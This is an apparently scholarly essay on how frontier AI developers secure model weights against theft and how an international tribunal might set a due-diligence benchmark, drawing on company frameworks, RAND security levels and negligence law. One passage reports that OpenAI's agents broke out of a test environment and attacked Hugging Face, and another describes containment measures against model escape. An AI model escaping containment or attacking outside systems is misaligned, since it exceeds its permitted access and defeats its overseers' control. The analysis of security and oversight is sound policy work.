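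Anthropic's changelog gives two reasons for the change. The danger that ASL-3 addresses arises when many people can use an unguarded model to make weapons, and Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats all the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It also argued that few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the overall risk.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable as a claim about probability, but it neglects what happens afterwards. A developer can patch a jailbreak within days, but nobody can recall stolen weights. If one employee posts the file online, everyone gets the unguarded model, which is the outcome Anthropic was worried about. The second reason shows that the risk may be small, but a company can still reasonably promise to guard against a small risk. If the difficulty was that Anthropic could not yet guarantee protection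 against such people, it might have done better to say so.

Anthropic signed the EU Code, published two months later, which does not let signatories leave insiders out. This prescribed minimum corrected the company's own, and Anthropic must now explain to the AI Office how it defends against some of the people its voluntary standard had just excluded.

Although their scope changed, the controls were substantial. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of planned measures, which it called non-binding. Employees would need a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access to the weights. Every company computer would run only approved software. The security team would plant decoy systems, including fake model weights, to expose anyone who accessed them. Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company adopted,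 which included limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are such a large file, these limits give the security team time to notice a theft. If the secure network lets out ten megabits per second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 18 days of uninterrupted copying to steal.

Anthropic activated these measures when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that the model had done so. A state could fairly cite that decision in favor of self-authored standards.

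### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

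The industry column and Anthropic's own plans differ most on security. For models that could substitute for scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, the industry column calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while Anthropic itself plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that automate AI research, the industry column again calls for SL4 and adds protection against malicious insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic plans to fund "moonshot" security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and publish reports on the results. The research may produce excellent security, but Anthropic does not promise to reach a particular level.

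Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build defences while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened and describes the change as preparation for it. The company had also found lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid", and now prefers to state what a developer must be able to argue about its security and which attackers the argument must cover.

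The policy relies on disclosure in place of the old commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its security measures and how well they work. It must then keep its practices in line with that description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Because of the "or", Anthropic may drop a control without breaching the policy if it reports the change later, although it should try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

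In the same policy, Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. The reviewer reads a nearly unredacted version and publishes comments. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, may also request a review. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because no established organisations do such work.

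Anthropic has since done more than these terms require. In November 2026 it postponed training its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company wanted time to improve the protection of its weights, among other things, and had built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The written policy did not require Anthropic to wait for better weight security in these circumstances but left it free to do so, as the company had made explicit in April after readers asked. A competitor or regulator would need more detail than these reports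 give to copy this higher standard.

### OpenAI before and after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership may reject its recommendations.

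OpenAI's framework lists security controls for models at the High level but none for those at Critical. Instead, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. This promise is stricter than most rules if the company reaches that level with time to spare, but it postpones deciding how much security such a model needs until the company has the strongest reasons to decide quickly.

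In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the attack, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It confirmed the finding in September. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so its weights would be among the files of most interest to a foreign intelligence service.

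OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), many research projects involving Astra or cyberattacks stayed on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power.

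Most of these changes concern models that try to escape, but some of the same defences also protect against theft. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside virtual machines and behind network barriers that cut off the entire computing cluster. The company has teams of its strongest models try to escape. An intruder who reached such a cluster would also struggle to send several terabytes of weights out of it.

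A blog post is a weaker kind of standard than a framework because OpenAI can change the practice it describes without recording a revision. If the rewritten framework requires the network barriers, a tribunal could cite them as something a leading developer considered necessary. If it doesn't, a lawyer for a less careful company could describe them as one firm's response to a single summer's embarrassing events.

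### Google DeepMind raises a level, Meta changes a threshold

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added detail. It published its first framework in May 2024 and announced recommended security levels for each dangerous capability in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of April 2026 raised the recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation to the new Security Level 2+. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports the higher level but describes the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgement.

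Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at 2+ for cyberattacks are open to question. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists such attacks. But it argues that automated defences and social adaptation could follow a theft, so higher security and the resulting "costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. This assumes that defenders would learn of the theft and act faster than the thief. The framework also has only one critical level for cyberattacks. A model with Astra's abilities and a much weaker one that just crossed the threshold would both get the 2+ recommendation, unless the stronger model also reached the thresholds for AI research. OpenAI treats the two as different cases.

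Meta's revision made its risk thresholds stricter but may have weakened its promise to stop development. In 2025 the thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that offered no more help than a rival's might never reach them. Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), they depend on whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. In 2025 Meta also wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical risk, "we will stop development" and apply the measures in a table. The corresponding 2026 sentence mentions only the measures in the table, so whether the promise has weakened depends on what that table requires.

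### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each connect their own precautions to what other companies do, and they do it in different ways.

Under a clause introduced in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI reasons that such a release raises overall risk whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

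These conditions would be useful to a tribunal, especially the public acknowledgement, which would leave a dated record that a standard had been lowered and why. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is harder to apply to weights, because OpenAI can test another company's chatbot for weak safeguards but has no lawful way to test the security of its weights.

Google DeepMind's security levels reflect the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", and the company says its recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". The levels are recommendations for Google DeepMind too. Before it further develops or deploys a dangerous model, it can find the security acceptable if it meets the recommended level or if the company judges it adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding the protection of other models with similar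 capabilities. It can also find the security acceptable if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

If Google DeepMind built a model that could automate its research teams, its framework would recommend SL4. But if two rivals already guarded such models at about SL2, the framework would allow the company to match them, judge SL2 adequate and continue. The clause does not specify whether the company must match the best-protected comparable model or any comparable model, and it does not require an announcement like OpenAI's. I think this is the most permissive of the three clauses, though Google DeepMind adds that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels.

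Anthropic keeps its baseline precautions whatever other developers do, and only its higher precautions depend on what others do. Two commitments in an appendix to its policy could require it to delay a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument for its own, Anthropic must match their precautions or delay.

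In the most likely situation, several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Neither commitment then requires a delay, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors are not all careful. Another clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but not to delay a model to do so.

All three companies rely on the claim that one firm's precautions achieve little if others are careless. The model of five developers with independent risks allows a rough test of it. Suppose one developer can cut its own yearly risk of losing its weights from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The probability that at least one set of weights escapes then falls by

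(0.20 − 0.01) × (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If the other four each run a 1 per cent risk, the chance of a leak falls by about 18 percentage points. If they each run a 20 per cent risk, it falls by about 8 points. The companies are partly right, because careless rivals more than halve the benefit, but 8 points is still a large reduction in the chance of an irreversible loss. The benefit nearly disappears only when a leak elsewhere is close to certain.

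If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' weak security to justify its own. Because developers cannot inspect one another's defences, a mistaken belief that rivals are careless may be enough to lower security. Anthropic seems to accept that companies cannot solve this among themselves. It writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and decided which safety arguments were adequate, and if countries harmonised their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. That amounts to asking for a prescribed standard, or at least for an outside judge of self-authored ones.

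### What outside scores measure

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and sixteen companies eventually signed. One commitment was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Signatories agreed to limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment.

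*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average overall score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On weight security, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

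A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had met the commitment. A company that scored zero may still guard its weights, and some of the sixteen sell software built largely on other firms' models. The study's method supports its conclusion that companies should disclose how they keep their commitments in a form others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses expert judgement instead of a fixed rubric. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind received C, and the other five (xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies) received D or lower. The six graded areas include safety frameworks and information sharing but not weight security, so a company's grade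 may not reflect how well it protects its weights.

Scores of this kind measure what companies publish. They show which firms have promised nothing, and a state that hosts such a firm can hardly claim that it did not know. They cannot account for defences that a company sensibly keeps secret or published controls that fail in practice. According to Mathur, Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that this was typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had shared the highest grade in the index. Readers of its public documents could not have counted those flaws, and apparently neither could the company before the search.

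## Which firm's practice would set the benchmark

Developers promise different levels of weight security, and some reserve the right to relax their precautions when a rival does. An international tribunal judging a host state's diligence would need a single level as its benchmark. It could base that level on what developers do, and would then have to choose whose practice counts, or it could base the level on the danger and treat practice as secondary. These approaches give very different benchmarks for the same group of firms.

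### Four rules and who would argue for them

In a hypothetical case, weights leak from one developer, someone uses the model to do serious damage abroad, and the injured state brings a claim against the developer's host state. The developers' own frameworks lack a common scale for security, but in this hypothetical an expert has ranked every developer on one such as RAND's.

The host state of a careless developer would argue for the *lowest practice*, that of the least secure firm. It could say that no treaty sets a minimum, that other governments tolerate equally lax firms, and that a tribunal should not impose obligations states never accepted.

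The *median* is the security level of the middle firm when all are ranked. A claimant would cite it against a laggard, and the host of an ordinary developer would cite it as a defence. A tribunal might like it because it looks like a finding about normal practice rather than the judges' own opinion of how much security is enough. It also requires only a ranking, whereas an average would assume that moving from level 1 to 2 adds as much security as moving from 3 to 4, which nobody has shown.

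If the leak came from any firm except the leader, a claimant would prefer the *best available practice* as the benchmark, and could cite the Seabed Chamber's warning about states "of convenience". The leader's host state might agree, since its developer already pays for that protection and competing developers do not.

Finally, a tribunal could use a *risk-derived level*, meaning the security that the danger justifies, regardless of what firms do. A claimant would need this rule if the whole industry were lax. States that host no frontier developer have a lasting interest in it, because they are exposed to leaks and would pay little for the precautions. But a host state could also invoke it, for example to argue that the danger was low because the thief gained nothing that was not already free to download.

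### Five firms and a retreat

Suppose five developers have security at levels 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the danger of their models justifies level 3. Both level-3 firms then cut their security to level 2, although the models are as dangerous as before.

| Rule | Benchmark before | Firms below it | Benchmark after | Firms below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest practice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
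| Best available | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk-derived | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Under the lowest-practice rule, the benchmark is the level of the least secure firm, so no firm in the group can fall below it. If the firm at level 1 stopped protecting its weights altogether, the benchmark would drop to zero. A tribunal that adopted this rule could never find a breach by comparing one of these firms with the benchmark.

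If the median is the benchmark, fewer firms fall short after the retreat, although average security is worse. The firm that was already at level 2 becomes compliant without doing anything. A retreat by one level-3 firm would have been enough to cause this, since the levels would then be 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, with a median of 2. The firms need not conspire to lower the benchmark. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that one company's irresponsible practices may have a "contagion effect", weakening other companies' incentives to be careful.

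The best-practice rule still works after the retreat, but it depends entirely on the security of one firm, the leader. If the leader's security is extravagant, the other four companies are in breach even though theirs is reasonable. The benchmark also falls for everyone if the leader relaxes. If the leader expected courts to treat its defences as everyone's minimum, the rest of the industry might press it not to disclose them.

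The risk-derived rule is the only one under which more firms fall short when more firms become careless. Its weakness is that I assumed the danger justified level 3. In a real case the parties would dispute that level, and American negligence law offers the best-known method for arguing about it.

### The tugs without radios

American courts have debated for about a century whether an industry's usual practice determines what counts as reasonable care. Their decisions do not bind international tribunals, but these tribunals may draw on general principles found in domestic legal systems.

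In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) wrote for the appeal court that an evening radio forecast of stronger winds should have led them to shelter behind the breakwater. The tugs never received the forecast, because the only receivers on board belonged to the crews and did not work. The owners could say they were no less careful than others in their trade, since only one coastal line supplied its tugs with radios.

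In *The T.J. Hooper*, quoted here from Whitney's abridged text for economics students, Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But he held that common prudence is never strictly the measure of reasonable prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide what is required, and some precautions are so imperative that even universal neglect does not excuse omitting them.

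Hand did not need to go that far. He found no custom, since some tugs had radios and others did not, and concluded that those who thought the device necessary were right and the others "too slack". That narrower ruling helps a claimant who argues from best practice, but it depended on an adequate set being cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and obviously protective. Anthropic's limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights may be a fair modern counterpart, if other developers can install it as cheaply. Hardware that is still experimental is not a fair counterpart.

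In the same opinion, Hand rejected the barge owners' plea that they had used due diligence to make the barges seaworthy, because the record did not show it. Their inspections of the pumps had been perfunctory.

### The Hand formula

Fifteen years later Hand set out a general test in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A row of barges in New York harbour broke loose after a tug's crew adjusted its lines, and a tanker's propeller holed one barge, the *Anna C*. Her attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank. The court made her owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking, because nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat if someone aboard had reported the leak.

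Hand explained that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Most precautions lower a probability without removing it. If a measure cuts the yearly risk from P₀ to P₁, the comparison becomes

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Suppose a developer has a 4 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and a theft would do $10 billion of harm. A measure that cut the risk to 1 per cent would prevent an expected $300 million of harm a year (0.03 × $10 billion). If it costs $100 million a year, the developer must adopt it under the formula, even if no other developer has. A second measure that cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would prevent only $50 million of expected harm a year, so the developer could reasonably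 decline it at the same cost.

For model weights, both the probability of a loss (P) and its size (L) are open to challenge. Harbour pilots had seen many barges break loose, but there are almost no publicly confirmed thefts of weights from which to calculate a rate. RAND's levels describe which attackers a defence should stop, without attaching probabilities. Unlike gales, thieves also respond to defences, so one firm's risk depends partly on how well its rivals are protected.

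The harm is even more uncertain, because it depends on what the model can do, who obtains it and how well the victims have prepared. If the host state's expert puts the harm at $3 billion, the measure is worth $90 million and falls just short, but if the claimant's expert puts it at $1 trillion, the measure is worth $30 billion and almost any defence passes. Neither figure is obviously absurd. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses hypothetical harms from $200 billion to $5 trillion.

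The dispute matters much less for cheap precautions. A $1 million measure with the same effect would be justified if a theft did more than about $33 million of harm, and hardly anyone would deny that stealing a frontier model would do more harm than that. The formula can therefore set the lower part of a benchmark fairly reliably, but it becomes unreliable for expensive choices, such as whether to defend against a foreign intelligence service.

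A further difficulty arises if no available defence can stop the attackers a developer should expect. Ramakrishnan's article reports an argument by the law professor Gabriel Weil that courts deciding negligence can consider only whether a defendant should have taken additional precautions, and cannot condemn the decision to carry on a dangerous activity. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do condemn such decisions, and cites a remark by Lord Reid, a judge in what was then Britain's highest court, that people should not play cricket on a ground where doing so creates a substantial risk to others. I think Ramakrishnan is right about the principle. Applied to model weights, it would mean that the lack of an adequate defence is an argument against creating or keeping the model, and that a host state might have to consider forbidding developers from doing so.

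### Does the least careful firm define diligence?

Critics of self-authored standards fear that required diligence will fall to the level of the most careless developer. Whether that happens depends on how much weight courts give to industry custom.

If custom is conclusive, a defendant who follows the trade's usual practice cannot be negligent. Even then, the benchmark would normally be common practice, which is closer to the median than to the minimum. The least careful firm escapes liability only if practice varies so much that no custom exists, because it can then argue that it did not depart from one. Developers' security practices vary this much, so the critics' fear is realistic under a conclusive-custom rule.

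Medicine is the usual example of a field where courts have largely let a profession set its own standard. Ramakrishnan notes that several scholars have proposed a professional standard of care for AI developers modelled on it. One of them, Choi, observes in *AI Malpractice* (2024) that public oversight of AI so far runs through private governance and self-regulation. Choi has also called the US government's voluntary AI risk framework underdetermined. If courts treated AI developers as professionals and gave them the deference traditionally given to doctors, the few companies at the frontier would largely determine the standard that bound them. Doctors are numerous, licensed and trained outside the hospitals that employ them, which are safeguards that frontier developers lack.

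If custom is only evidence, the fear is mostly unfounded. In ordinary negligence law, evidence of custom also tends to hurt firms that fall short of it more than it helps firms that follow it. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as "strongly probative of negligence", whereas compliance with regulation is usually necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. The plaintiff in a New York case, *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), relied on evidence of custom. According to the extract in the Open Casebook, an expert testified that shatterproof glass had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s, so that by 1976 the plaintiff's ordinary glass door no longer met accepted standards. Safety organisations and federal publications had warned about plain glass over the same period. A claimant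 state could use frontier AI frameworks and published security guidance in the same way.

Solomon's proposal, made in writing about the jury's role in tort cases, falls between the two positions. It uses presumptive rules that defer to signs of social norms such as statutes, custom and the market. Applied to a dispute between states, such rules would presume the host state diligent if its developer matched common practice, and the claimant could rebut this by showing that the practice itself lagged behind what diligence requires. This would give developers some predictability, but it would also shift the burden of proving the lag to the injured state, which has the least access to the developers' records.

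International decisions point toward treating custom as evidence. In its 2025 climate opinion the International Court of Justice required diligence to be determined objectively, and in *Pulp Mills* it compared the mill with a technical document, not with the practice of other mill owners. This reading of custom is tentative, however, because courts have never adopted a single rule on its role. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether custom should decide if a barge could be left unattended at night. He also cited an 1843 case in which a court held a schooner's owners liable although the harbour's custom was to leave vessels empty.

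The critics' claim therefore holds in a weaker form. A tribunal that treats practice as evidence needs other evidence to weigh against it, such as the cost and effect of the defences that the developer rejected. Developers hold most of that information. If neither state can produce it, the judges may fall back on common practice, and the benchmark would be roughly the median, which was unstable in the example.

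### When similar weights are free to download

Several companies deliberately publish the weights of capable models, which raises a more serious problem than careless rivals do. If one of these models is as capable as the stolen one, the thief has gained little except perhaps convenience, and the host state can argue that better security would not have prevented any harm.

The four rules give different results when the comparison includes developers that publish their weights. Such a developer is at level zero because it has nothing to guard, and under the lowest-practice rule, one is enough to reduce the benchmark to zero. Adding two to the original five firms gives levels 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the median drops from 3 to 2. The best available practice remains 4, although that level of security is pointless for a model that anyone can already obtain. A claimant would argue that publication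 is not a security practice and that the tribunal should compare only companies that try to keep their weights private. That seems right for the median, which is meant to show how companies typically protect weights they want to keep private.

Even if open developers are excluded from the benchmark, their public models still reduce the harm that a theft adds, which is L in the Hand formula, whether or not publishing them was wise. Suppose a stolen model would do $10 billion of harm spread evenly over a year, and the thief's advantage ends when a comparable public model appears. Each month of remaining lead accounts for about $833 million of harm, so cutting the yearly theft risk by three percentage points is worth about $25 million for each month of lead. The $100 million measure is then justified only if the lead exceeds four months. In 2026 the best closed models led public ones by less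 than a year, which may be enough to justify the measure for a new model, but perhaps not for an old one.

This calculation probably understates the value of security, because a thief with a new cyber capability may do most of the damage in the first weeks, before anyone has repaired the affected software. "Comparable" models must also be comparable in their dangerous capabilities, and the EU Code's exemption for models weaker than a public one leaves this point unsettled.

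To account for open release, the benchmark could require less security for each closed model as open models catch up with it, instead of holding a company to one level for as long as it keeps the weights. This would be more accurate but harder to administer, because someone would have to keep comparing closed models with open ones in each area of danger.

Open release may also change what diligence requires of the state. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law applies to a developer that publishes a model without adequate testing, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds. If states have a duty to keep dangerous weights from spreading, a state that supervised its companies' security but ignored their open releases would have addressed the smaller source of spread. A claimant state whose own companies publish similar models would have a weaker claim, because the host state could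 point to the claimant's own standards, which the International Law Commission's 2001 articles count as a relevant factor.

### Could the leading developers pull the others up?

Supporters of self-authored standards can answer that the examples so far have involved only downward movement. Suppose the two firms at level 3 joined the leader at level 4. The levels would then be 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4, and the median would rise from 3 to 4 without new legislation. The careless firm would be further below the benchmark and easier to condemn, although its weights would be as exposed as before. Pressure from customers, insurers, courts and public opinion might lead firms to move up in this way.

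Large customers can refuse to buy from an insecure developer, and governments are the most promising customers to apply this pressure. Ramakrishnan cites a press report that Los Alamos National Laboratory installed an OpenAI model on a supercomputer that later moved to a classified network. That arrangement protects the laboratory's copy but does not by itself protect the copies on OpenAI's own servers, so a purchaser concerned about theft would need contract terms covering the developer's whole operation.

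Buyers in different countries might also push firms toward a common level. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that some practitioners think "convergence through practice" is the most likely route, with voluntary commitments becoming shared assessments and market expectations. It also reports a sceptical argument that strict rules in one market need not spread, because a company can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and others much less. Another author argues, however, that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would be so expensive that the Code would become a global baseline for its signatories.

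For weight security the second argument is stronger. A developer can vary its paperwork by country, but weights stolen from any server are equally useful, so guarding only the European copies achieves little. This holds for companies that have signed the Code or fear the Commission. Schwab and colleagues' own data suggest that pressure from elsewhere is weak. They studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and covered risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, but not weight security. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, yet only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

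Insurers could reward security by charging careless developers more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) identifies room for growth in AI-related insurance and discusses AI systems as targets of cyberattacks. But there is no public evidence that any insurer bases premiums on how well a developer guards its weights. Actuaries would have little data to work with because so few thefts are known, and a catastrophe would exceed policy limits.

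Liability has a firmer legal basis. Ramakrishnan argues that if an employee stole a poorly protected model and used it to kill people, the victims could sue the developer for negligence, and cites a 2008 Florida decision that someone who holds anthrax owes a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. Product liability would not apply, because the developer never sold or distributed the stolen copy. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) offers state legislatures a model bill that would declare frontier models to be products. Even if a state enacted it, product liability might not cover stolen weights unless the statute also dropped the requirement of a sale or distribution.

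The main limit is the company's size. One of Ramakrishnan's examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets, a possible harm of $200 billion and three safety regimes. The table adds the expected costs under strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm it causes, even if it was careful, until its assets run out.

| Regime | Cost | Risk of the harm | Expected harm to everyone | Cost plus the developer's own expected loss |
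|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The public would want the comprehensive regime, since the extra $150 million removes $800 million of expected harm, but the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a firm that takes enough care can escape liability. The figures support this only in part. If courts required the advanced regime, the developer would pay $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic regime's $60 million. If they required the comprehensive regime, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic one and accepting the risk of bankruptcy. Liability can therefore move a firm of this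 size from the basic regime to the advanced one, but the more valuable move to the comprehensive regime needs regulation or conscience. A richer developer would go further because it would have more to lose.

Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law gives a company's lawyers a useful argument, because they can tell management that meeting or exceeding best practice offers some protection against ruin. But the law also discourages developers from investigating their own weaknesses, since a written record of them creates evidence for future plaintiffs. Other firms may therefore learn less about what good practice is. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a final judgment can take years or decades and that most viable claims settle before then, which leaves few rulings for other developers to follow.

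Evidence that concern for reputation improves security is mixed. Most of the companies that promised the White House to protect their model weights did not describe how they do so, though some may have improved their security quietly. The leading companies have done better more recently. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security level, and Anthropic delayed a model partly to protect its weights, though it also weakened its written commitments that year. A tribunal would find evidence of a rising benchmark more easily in news reports than in Anthropic's own written standard.

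## Weight security standards written by outsiders

A tribunal that does not want to measure a developer against its rivals needs a standard written by an outsider. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice could use an industry reference document. The closest equivalent for model weights is RAND's 2024 report, which introduced the security levels SL1 to SL5. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use these levels in their frameworks, and the EU Code takes its minimum attacker from the same report. US agencies and standards bodies have since written or begun their own texts. The most specific of these, a US export rule, told companies how to store weights abroad, but two days before companies had to start complying, the government announced that it would not enforce the rule.

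### From 38 routes to five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government information security specialists, senior security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published records of attacks, it listed 38 ways someone could steal weights. It included most of them because it found evidence that attackers had used them successfully. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented expected them to emerge, or because several said that states had already used them in secret.

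Fifteen of the routes are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee out of a password or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. Five are specific to AI, such as querying a model so often that its answers can be used to train an imitation. The other 18 include reading signals that equipment gives off, breaking into a building, tampering with a supplier's product, bribing staff and planting a job candidate. Some of the tools are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

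RAND then defined five classes of attacker, each with all the abilities of the class below. The classes are amateurs; professionals looking for easy targets; criminal syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading state agencies; and the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack route was for each class against an average technology company. RAND generally put each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for the first three classes but higher for states, so a developer that plans only for criminals and insiders can leave all eight open.

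A judge can therefore trace a measure's place in SL4 back to an attack route and a score, which most company frameworks don't allow. But the scores are rough, because many experts gave only ranges or comments. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and it adjusted the final lists through further consultation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
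|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, encryption on a best-effort basis | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, software that hinders copying, insider-threat programme | 2 |
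| SL4 | Routine operations of leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving it, integrity tests for some staff | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the last column shows how quickly the requirements grow. Adding independent layers of defence sharply reduces the risk of a breach. If an attacker has a 30 per cent chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 9 per cent with two layers (0.3²), about 0.8 per cent with four and about 0.007 per cent with eight. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that one event defeats every layer at once, such as a bribe to an administrator who controls them all, the total risk stays above 1 per cent however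 many layers the company adds. Independence is harder to inspect than the number of layers, because judging it takes an expert.

### What RAND claimed for the levels

RAND wrote that its lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. Its security levels match defences to attackers, but RAND did not say which attackers a given model must withstand. A claimant could therefore use the report to show that a developer's defences were at about SL2, but would need evidence of how dangerous the model was to show that the developer owed SL3.

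Cost and effort rise significantly with each level. SL4 causes developers much more inconvenience and lost productivity than SL3, and may require them to change how they set up data centres. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It expected that reaching SL5 would require further research and probably help from the national security community, and warned that some of the work could take years. A company that starts on the higher levels only once its model is dangerous will therefore be late, so RAND advises companies in a hurry to begin the slowest measures while they are still completing the lower levels.

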